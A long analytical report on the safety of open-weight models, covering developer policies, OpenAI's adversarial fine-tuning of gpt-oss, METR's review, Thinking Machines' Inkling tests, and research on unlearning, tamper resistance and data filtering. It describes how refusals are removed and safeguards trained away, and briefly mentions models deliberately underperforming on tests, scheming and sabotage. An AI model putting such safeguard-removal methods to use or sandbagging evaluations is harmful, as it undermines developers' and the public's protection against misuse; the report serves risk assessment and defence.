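### Alibaba and Tencent

By contrast, Alibaba and Tencent have announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to lower the risks of releasing the weights, Guancha reports. In principle, this suits open release better than refusal training does, because removing a model's refusals can't restore a missing skill. Under this approach, developers also take responsibility for preventing misuse by outsiders before release.

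Alibaba's decisions matter especially because most of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted came from its Qwen models. If Qwen models were weak at hacking, most of those derivatives would be too, at least until someone trained them to hack better.

Guancha doesn't report how the companies will reduce their models' hacking ability or by how much. Doing so is difficult because finding security flaws draws on the same skills as writing and repairing software, which many customers want. If Alibaba and Tencent only teach their models to refuse hacking requests, or to do badly on hacking tests, fine-tuning could quickly undo the change. The companies could show whether the reduction holds up by publishing hacking scores from before it, after it, and after a serious attempt to reverse it.

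### Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy has been described as China's first frontier-risk policy written specifically for open weights. If so, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax had not published an equivalent when DeepSeek's policy appeared.

This is a serious gap for Moonshot. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open model in early December, so it is a strong candidate for the reference model that separates L1 from L2 in some areas. DeepSeek's rules would have required a red-line analysis and a committee vote for a model in that position.

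By December 2025, Zhipu had not published the framework it promised at Seoul, although it co-wrote the November guide that recommends hostile fine-tuning tests. Co-writing the guide does not commit Zhipu to following it, but a short statement that it applies the guide to its own models would largely provide that commitment.

MiniMax launched its new flagship model, M4, on 4 December, according to TechNode. If the company publishes the weights, that would be a good time to report whether it tested the model without filters and after fine-tuning.

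### Chinese policy on open release

The Chinese state tolerates open releases, since at least seven domestic developers make them. Its main guidance on AI safety is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, whose name is easily confused with that of the framework DeepSeek borrowed from. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that version 2.0 came out in September 2025, a year after the national committee for cybersecurity standards released the first version. It replaced a static list of risks with a method for managing AI over its whole life cycle.

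Managing risk over a model's whole life cycle suits a hosted model, which its developer can monitor from training to retirement. When the weights are open, thousands of people unknown to the developer share control of the model after release, so a developer that promises to cover "the whole life cycle" has to specify who is responsible for that period. DeepSeek claims to manage risk over a model's full life cycle, but most of its binding conditions apply before publication. After publication, it mainly monitors the model, collects feedback and prepares the next version.

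## Testing the worst case by fine-tuning the model first

DeepSeek plans to test its open models with the outer filters off but the weights unchanged. In an adversarial fine-tuning test, the developer goes further and retrains the model before measuring it. OpenAI described such a test in detail when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab ran a fine-tuning study on its first models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, released in July 2026.

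A high score on such a test proves that somebody can make the model that dangerous. Careless testing tends to lower the score, so a reassuring result may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough.

### The steps of the test

The testers have a choice to make at each of seven steps.

1. Choose an attacker and a budget. The testers decide how much skill, data and computing power their imagined attacker has. If they imagine a hobbyist with one graphics card, a good result reveals very little about a criminal group with a million dollars. They can leave out anyone able to train an equally good model from nothing, since that attacker doesn't need the release.

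2. Remove the refusals. Afterwards the model should refuse almost nothing and be as able as before. Suppose a model would score 45 on the invented scale used earlier if it tried every question, but it still refuses a fifth of them. A tester who marks refusals as wrong answers records 36. This does happen: *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study of models trained to help with everything, found leftover refusals in some of them. Clumsy removal can also damage the model and lower its score that way, so the testers need a check on its ordinary abilities too.

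3. Train the model in the dangerous skill. This takes data that experts have chosen or written. With too little of it, or the wrong kind, the score barely moves, and the testers may conclude that the model can't learn the skill when they simply failed to teach it.

4. Add tools. An attacker can let the model search the web, run programs and try again when it fails. Someone who tests it with nothing but a text box is testing a weaker system than the attacker will use.

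5. Measure. If the tasks are so hard that every model scores zero, nobody can see whether the training helped. The timing matters as well. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, note that evaluators traditionally measure a model only before and after an attack, and they offer software that follows it throughout. If a dangerous skill peaks halfway through and then fades as further training damages the model, a single test at the end will miss the peak. A model might also notice the test and do worse on purpose. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues list evaluations that still work in that case as a research priority.

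6. Compare the result with other models. The choice of which open models to tune matters here, as the marginal-risk examples showed. Comparing with a closed model that the developer has already judged safe is convenient, but the comparison inherits any mistake in that earlier judgement.

7. Decide. The testers should write down the pass mark before they see the scores. Otherwise they can always find a reason why the score they got is just low enough.

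Some mistakes make the model look more dangerous than it is. For example, training on questions too similar to those in the final test will exaggerate the model's skill. A developer that wants to release the weights has a strong reason to find and correct that mistake, but less reason to look for mistakes that make the model look safer than it is.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe an attacker who has technical expertise, a strong reinforcement learning system, the ability to collect harmful training data, and a seven-figure dollar compute budget, but who can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker is far better equipped than the researchers who removed Llama 2's safety training for under $200, and few of the people who upload uncensored models to Hugging Face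 could match it.

The team simulated this attacker using the same training system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They worked with a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, so their figures differ slightly from those in the model card.

The team ran an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment the model kept its score on a benchmark of difficult science questions. All the later versions started from this model or included the same training.

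Wallace and colleagues didn't train a version for AI self-improvement because they reasoned that gpt-oss was far below High in that category and that modest further training was unlikely to change this.

### Training for biology

For biology, the team gave the model a web browser and trained it to use the browser while reasoning, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing raises biology scores a good deal. The training data combined public question sets, internal ones from OpenAI, and a new set of laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 had inserted errors for the model to find. The team made this last set because early versions lagged furthest behind human experts at finding errors.

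OpenAI then ran four biology tests of its own. It compared the results with those from a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests and from three open models as released (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how, by multiple choice | 80% | 1 point ahead | Level with Kimi K2 |
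| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Behind | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in protocols that aren't online | Score at the 80th percentile of 12 experts | Behind | Clearly ahead |

The free-response test is the best argument for fine-tuning a model before assessing its risk. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, but after fine-tuning it scored above the expert baseline. A developer who tested only the released version would have recorded the lowest possible risk on this test for a model that could be fine-tuned to beat the expert baseline.

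SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. Training on expert data, the expensive part, seems to have added less. So someone who downloads a copy with the refusals removed and connects it to a search tool probably gets much of what OpenAI got with a seven-figure budget. If the expert training had supplied most of the gain, only attackers with good data and plenty of computing power could have had it.

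The team also looked at whether limiting the model's biology training had made a difference. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training, but not in that of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With the refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology, so the reduction had protected very little, at least on these tests. Wallace and colleagues see a possible upside: an attacker may not gain much quickly by putting biology data back. They didn't test this, though, and they list restoring the removed documents among the things that might have raised the scores.

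### Training for hacking

The hacking tests used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. The team trained the model on 264 of them, from high-school, college and uncategorised sets, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model had a command line, common security software and a web browser, but the team blocked sites where people had posted solutions. The team also tested the model in five simulated networks, where the task takes a long chain of steps.

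After the training, scores on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss still scored below o3. In the simulated networks, all the models, including o3, scored zero unless the testers gave them hints.

Removing refusals and adding a browser, the two changes that had helped most in biology, did little for hacking. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Even after training, it didn't try to browse 74 per cent of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4 per cent of the time. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as misjudging how long a program would take, mishandling its tools or giving up on a good idea too early.

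Wallace and colleagues then tried several other ways to raise the score, including training on successful solutions by a predecessor of o3 and letting the model pick the best of several possible next moves. None added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts unnoticed when searching published source code for flaws, but would probably set off an alarm much sooner when attacking a live company network.

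The zero scores in the simulated networks show that the models of August 2025 were a long way from carrying out a whole attack, which was what OpenAI most needed to know. But because the original and fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss both scored zero, the test couldn't measure whether fine-tuning had brought the model any closer. Open models have since scored above zero on this kind of test. In the government test of Kimi K3, which used a different and longer simulated network, the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, Forkast reports. It still failed all 41 tasks in a separate test of running code on a target system, where the best American models completed 20. If a developer repeated OpenAI's hacking test on a leading open model of late 2026, fine-tuning could produce a measurable change in the score.

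### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model performed below o3 on average, and so fell below the High capability level, but that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability of open models. Other open models scored nearly as well on most of the biology tests, but on TroubleshootingBench even the unmodified gpt-oss scored higher than they did, by more than chance would explain.

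According to the original abstract, the findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they led the team to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The second wording is closer to what the experiment can support, because the decision to release also rested on judgements that the paper leaves to OpenAI's framework.

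OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the open rivals, so a rival that still matched it, as Kimi K2 did on practical know-how, was probably at least as capable.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests and a point higher on one of OpenAI's own. It was probably close to the threshold too, but it is hard to say how close because OpenAI didn't publish where the threshold lies on these tests.

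Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several limitations that might have made their result too low. Their dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agent software was simple, and other researchers had done better by having one agent delegate tasks to several others. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. They also advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small increases in risk can add up.

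### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR, to criticise its method. In October 2025, METR published an account of its recommendations and what happened to them.

OpenAI first showed the reviewers a detailed description of the training data, transcripts from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, and an early draft of the study with preliminary o4-mini results. The reviewers then met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI took their comments into account when it later ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. This is the right order, because flaws that reviewers find in finished work are seldom fixed.

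METR's role was narrow. OpenAI would consider recommendations for better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, or for further evaluations, only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and it could carry them out within 14 business days. It didn't ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but that OpenAI had it remove a comparison of how OpenAI defines High in the draft and in the published paper.

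METR made seventeen recommendations and marked six of them as urgent.

| METR's urgent request | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Found that an earlier version had overestimated performance, corrected it and retested every model |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with errors inserted by o3 |
| Show how scores change when the model gets more computing time per question | Published this for one biology test |
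| State what computing power, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have | Described one attacker, with a seven-figure budget |
| Separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability | Published results for a version with only the refusals removed |
| Publish clear criteria for High, and justify including ProtocolQA | Said that ProtocolQA measures error detection, which its other tests could not; did not publish the criteria |

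METR counts the first five as implemented, though some of OpenAI's answers are thin. For instance, METR asked about attackers with few resources, but OpenAI described a well-resourced one. OpenAI's choice is more useful for a worst-case estimate, but a regulator would also want to know what ordinary criminals could do with the model, since there are far more of them.

OpenAI counted nine of METR's seventeen recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight, perhaps because it regards the last request in the table as only partly met. The nine that METR doesn't count as adopted are four of its six proposed evaluations, two of its seven suggestions for drawing out more capability, two of its three requests for information, and its one suggested mitigation, which it had marked as low priority.

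The serious disagreement is about the criteria. METR paid close attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. If doing worse than experts on that test kept o3 below High, an error in the test could have changed the rating of o3 and of every model OpenAI compared with o3. OpenAI did find an error, and correcting it lowered the scores. The correction may have been entirely proper, but an outsider who doesn't know the pass mark can't tell how much it affected the ratings.

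In its published answer, OpenAI said it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, and OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it sets in advance. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

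OpenAI's approach has some merit. ProtocolQA shows that a fixed number can mislead when the test behind it is faulty, and experts who look at all the evidence can allow for that. But a company that has already set its thresholds loses little of this flexibility by sharing them. METR suggests a compromise in which the developer shares its current thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them. The developer could still override a threshold afterwards, but it would have to explain why.

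### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Inkling, the first model from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026), is meant for customers to fine-tune, and the company runs a service called Tinker where they can do so. Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed, but is a good base for customisation. When a developer expects most users to retrain its model, a safety test of the unmodified version covers the less common case.

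Thinking Machines Lab explained its approach on 31 July, about two weeks after releasing Inkling and a day after releasing the smaller Inkling-Small. The lab asks what harmful tasks a model can complete, how accessible the model is, and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. At each stage it wants to choose the most open option the evidence supports. A model it holds back today might become safe to open later, once defences improve.

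Its internal evaluations tested the two models in three ways. The first covered weapons and hacking. The second used a broad set of harmful requests, some of them made to a model using tools. The third mixed harmful prompts in text, images and audio, across 17 languages, with harmless prompts that looked similar. Both models' results were in line with those of other open models.

Four outside organisations also had access to Inkling before the release:

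- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated.

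This outside testing covered a wider range than the testing OpenAI arranged for its fine-tuning study, and the testers had the model itself, whereas METR had a draft paper and transcripts.

The third part was a fine-tuning study "to elicit worst-case capabilities". Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", which the company used to estimate what the model could do in weapons and hacking without its safeguards. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same work on the smaller model. Suppressing refusals is the second of the seven steps. Neither card mentions the third, training the model in a dangerous skill, or describes the imagined attacker or the budget.

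They don't give the variants' scores either, though they do give scores for the models as released. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of adversarial prompts, Inkling scored 78.0 per cent, against 36.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. That is a respectable result, but it measures refusals, which an attacker would remove. Anyone judging the release would find it more useful to have four measurements of dangerous ability for each model: as released, with refusals suppressed, after fine-tuning, and for the best open rival.

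### Why matching other models isn't enough

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company acknowledged the weakness of this marginal test, writing that a finding that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities available is "important but not sufficient". It therefore also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, how easily it can be customised, or its accessibility could make a harmful ability much easier to use.

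The reasoning is sound, because if two models score the same on a written biology test but only one can also analyse a photograph of a failed experiment, that one is more useful to a novice. Accessibility is easier to quantify. In its compressed form, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, spread over four or more high-end processors. Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes and can run on one. Yet Inkling-Small scores 80.2 per cent on a common software-engineering benchmark, against 77.6 for Inkling, so comparing their scores would not show the difference in hardware requirements.

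Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had noticed the same problem. They concede that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, though ease of fine-tuning or a lower rate of made-up answers might also matter.

However, all of Thinking Machines' additional considerations concern what Inkling adds to existing models. Unlike OpenAI, the company doesn't report comparing its fine-tuned model with a fixed level of danger.

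The company changed the order of its release steps for its next model. It launched Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026 with closed weights, available only through Tinker, and planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Customers could fine-tune the model in the meantime but couldn't download the results. This gives the company a chance to see what people turn the model into while it can still stop them. But a week is very short for this, and announcing the release in advance puts some pressure on the testers not to find anything.

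The marginal argument will also get harder to make. In July, Thinking Machines could say its models were not among the most capable. By November, Inkling 2 Small was ahead of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open on two of the coding benchmarks the company published, though behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on both. If a later model is the most capable open model in a risky area, the company will need a measure of danger that doesn't depend on what others have released.

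### Who else has run one

Among the other developers discussed so far, Meta has come closest to this test, with its results for a version of Muse Spark 1.1 that had never learned to refuse. Those results cover the removal of refusals but not the added training. Google, NVIDIA, Mistral and DeepSeek have no known rule requiring the test.

The cost may put some developers off, since few universities or small companies could spend a million dollars on computing to attack their own model. In August 2026 Thinking Machines offered grants for research on the safety of open models, each worth up to $50,000 in Tinker credits (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). That is at most a twentieth of the budget OpenAI gave its attacker. But removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the gain in OpenAI's biology test, so a cheap version may find most of what an expensive one would.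 A developer with little money should at least do those two steps and say plainly that it did no more.

### What the test leaves out

The test ends on release day, and people go on modifying the model for years afterwards.

Merging is hard to test in advance because it normally requires models with the same internal layout, usually descended from the same parent. A new model may have no publicly available relatives when it's released, and they appear over the following months. A developer could imitate some of these later models by training two specialized versions of its own model, one for biology and one for running long tasks, and merging them. OpenAI trained separate versions for biology and hacking, but doesn't report on a combination of the two in its study.

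An attacker could also build on an honest company's work. A biotechnology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for drug research and publish the result, leaving an attacker with most of the specialist training already done. METR gives almost exactly this example and notes that it fell outside the threat model it was asked to consider. OpenAI recognises in its study that harmless science training could also raise dangerous ability. But it assumes a lone attacker with a fixed budget, and there is no limit on the total training that can go into a family of derivatives.

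The test can't cover distillation from later models, because the developer can use only the teachers that exist when it runs the test. OpenAI used o3 to prepare biology data and a forerunner of o3 to supply solutions to hacking puzzles. The solutions didn't help, which suggests that gpt-oss couldn't learn much about hacking from the best teacher of the time. Closed models have since become far better at hacking, and training on their answers might help more, just as a stronger teacher produced a larger gain in Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiments.

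Fine-tuning methods and agent software will improve too. On the invented scale, the model that scored 58 after hostile fine-tuning was 12 points below the danger level. If better methods added 4 points a year, it would reach that level in three years even if nobody released a new model. Better software around a model might correct the failures that OpenAI saw in the hacking test, such as poor timekeeping and clumsy use of tools. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High, and that developers will then need new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning and a society better prepared for attacks.

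Scores on a released model can rise as methods improve, which is a practical reason to include a safety margin. To choose its size, a developer can estimate how fast scores on its older models have risen this way and multiply that rate by the number of years the new weights are likely to stay useful to an attacker. The result would be a rough estimate, but more reliable than choosing a margin by instinct.

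Finally, these tests measure how well a model can help someone who wants to do harm. They are much less informative about whether a model would cause harm that its user doesn't want. Apollo Research's work on Inkling addressed some of this, and Thinking Machines judged the model's potential for deception and sabotage to be well below that of the most capable models. But fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that some models trained not to refuse became misaligned in other ways, and that most were sycophantic or hard to steer. It also showed that more careful training can reduce these faults. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals so that it will help write crime novels is unlikely to take that care, and everyone who downloads the copy gets the faults too. A developer that has already made a refusal-free version to measure its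 skill at biology could, with little extra work, also check how it behaves when nobody is asking for anything dangerous.

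## Building safeguards that survive modification

If a fine-tuned version of a model scores too close to the danger level, the developer can keep the weights private or try to build in a safeguard that other people can't easily undo. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for how well a safeguard survives deliberate attempts to train it away.

They usually measure it by how much training an attacker needs. Some count steps, where one step is a single update of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. Others count tokens, the word fragments that models read, each about three quarters of an English word. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a definition that amounts to this:

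resistance = fewest steps in which any attack under consideration brings the model's error on the attacker's data down to a chosen level

A single fast attack determines how many steps a model can be said to withstand, even if many slower attacks failed before it. A claim that a model withstood 1,000 steps means only that none of the attacks tried had worked by then.

### Unlearning

A developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove that knowledge and leave the rest. One common method, RMU, trains the model so that text on the dangerous topic produces meaningless internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. The model then scores poorly on tests of the topic.

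*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on models that had unlearned hazardous material. The experimenters concluded that unlearning, like refusal training, mainly hides knowledge. Fine-tuning a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Another attack needed no retraining and raised the score on a biology test to 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning.

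Rosati and colleagues use an extreme case to explain how a model can appear to have lost all knowledge of a topic and still recover it at once. Setting a model's last layer to zero makes it give the same output to every question. That output contains no information about the topic, but the earlier layers are intact. In one version of this construction, a single training step restores the knowledge.

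### Training against simulated attacks

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, a training method that repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that the simulated attacks achieve less. Many similar methods followed, but researchers tested them in such different ways that they were hard to compare.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the same nine attacks on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions with added defences. It tried 40 settings for each attack and counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test. It graded the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1, and every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

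TAR lowered the worst score of Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to about 0.18, even before any attack. Few developers would accept that loss in general performance for such a small gain in safety.

Hossain and colleagues also showed that a weak test can make a defence look effective. When they limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of the training data harmful, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the attack scored at least 0.82 against every version of the two defences they examined this way. A defence like Booster could still help a business whose training data contains a few harmful examples, but it won't stop an attacker who chooses all the data.

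### Checking the "several hundred steps"

The Singapore Consensus says that the best tamper-resistant unlearning withstands only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outside researchers test it. The figure comes from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed about a dozen earlier studies. The paper contrasts this figure with the thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples that inventors of defences often report their methods can withstand.

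Part of that contrast comes from the units, since 10,000 examples at 16 per step make only 625 steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but label both figures "steps", which makes the inventors' claims look much more exaggerated than they were.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) supports the figure of several hundred steps. It retested several well-known unlearning methods in runs of up to 510 steps, and none prevented the model from relearning the material. Some slowed the attack, but only when the attacker changed the weights very gradually. The figure is best read as the most that outsiders have seen a defence survive, since some defences fail after ten examples. Casper is also a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, so the two documents count as one assessment, and the retest is better evidence.

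Newer methods may do better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that models regain less of their ability to answer biology and hacking questions when its technique is added to existing ones. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 36 per cent of biology questions correctly after relearning from 60 samples, compared with 63 per cent for the same unlearning method without the new defence. Guessing would give 25 per cent. But the researchers tested their own defences, and 60 samples is very little training data.

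### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which should take longer than recovering knowledge the model already has.

The main experiment is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI and AISI. Its filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. More than 90 per cent of documents passed without further checks. In an optional second stage, a small language model classified the flagged documents to determine which to remove. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

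O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their general abilities did not measurably suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific texts about the subject, and report that the filtered ones resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training had lasted. Harmless fine-tuning, which quickly undid one of those defences, did not teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

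The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which someone could rent for that long for roughly a hundred dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be a bigger obstacle. The benchmark they used and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data is a serious barrier, and nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need.

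### The 2026 retest

Rosati and colleagues attacked two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the strictly filtered one and the unfiltered one, by training each on part of a biology test for 293 steps. They then repeated the attack after adjusting the weights in a way that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers unchanged but affects how quickly it learns.

| Model | Correct on questions used in training | Correct on new questions |
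|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, adjusted to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, adjusted to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The last row weakens the case for filtering the most. An unfiltered model that still has its dangerous knowledge can be made to look about as resistant to tampering as a filtered one, so slow recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once one accounts for such adjustments.

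That goes somewhat further than their results. The faster filtered model caught up on the questions it was trained on but was still 6 points behind on new ones, although with three runs per model this gap could be partly chance. Some of its gain may also have come from learning how the test works, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the full benchmark right. The retest does show that a faster attack than the original exists, so a developer shouldn't treat 10,000 steps as a guarantee.

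### Pushing the knowledge away during training

No filter removes every document on a dangerous subject from the training data, and a model can learn some of that subject from related ones. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore added a second safeguard to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, it took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting that kind of text. The paper used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

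They then counted how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Filtering whole documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
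| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the attack took 20 times as long against suppression as against filtering alone. Suppression did little damage to general ability and somewhat more to biology, the most closely related subject. The advantage grew with size, which is encouraging, although Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or fifteen to twenty novels. After a longer attack, the suppressed models also answered medical questions at least as well as those trained with token filtering.

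Filtering alone withstood 100,000 tokens of further training in this study and 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, a 3,000-fold difference. The studies covered different subjects and model sizes, and they also used different criteria for when filtering had failed. This study measured when the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, while *Deep Ignorance* tested the model's answers to biology questions. A claim about tamper resistance means little unless it specifies what the attacker was trying to achieve.

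### What filtering can't remove

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the summary of a scientific paper, but not without it. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics, stopped the models from using the summary until the team also fine-tuned them. No combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

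O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where someone has to know what to look for and how the findings fit together. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model trained in a subject will search it better than one that wasn't, as human experts do, but they know of no direct test on large models. In OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, much of the improvement in biology came from a web browser, which is a reason to test a filtered model with search switched on.

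Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Detailed facts about pathogens appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of them. Toxic language and willingness to help with crimes don't depend on rare facts, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering aimed at these behaviours gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning.

Hacking ability is even harder to remove, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Removing published attack code and descriptions of particular flaws from the training data might slow a novice, but a strong programming model could work out much of it again. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem, and Alibaba and Tencent will have to deal with it to reduce their models' hacking ability as they have announced.

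Even in biology, filtering training data can remove too much. A hospital might be poorly served by a model that has never read about dangerous viruses, even if that model is safer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and proposes filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents.

### Filters in released models

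gpt-oss is the best documented case among major open releases, and the result was disappointing, since roughly halving the material from several biology datasets had protected very little. Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of filtering that didn't work. It is weaker evidence against filtering in general, because half of a large collection can still teach a great deal, and gpt-oss differed in other ways from o4-mini, the model OpenAI compared it with. *Deep Ignorance* compared models that were alike except for their data, and its strictest filter removed every document it flagged.

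Other developers disclose less. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. "Filtering" may not refer to removing material about weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the training data of a new language model, Beam, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. A useful disclosure would include the subjects filtered, the share of data removed, and the model's scores after hostile fine-tuning with and without search.

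### Credit for lasting safeguards

Tse and colleagues make durability part of the release decision. In their framework, the risk that remains after an open release depends largely on whether a model's safety training survives further training. They call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but don't say how much a good filter should lower the model's risk rating.

A framework can reward durable safeguards without mentioning them if it requires tests of the fine-tuned model. On the invented scale, if filtering lowered the model's score after hostile fine-tuning from 58 to 50, the score would fall below the limit of 55 set by a 15-point safety margin. Tests under OpenAI's and Meta's rules on fine-tuning would, in principle, detect this improvement.

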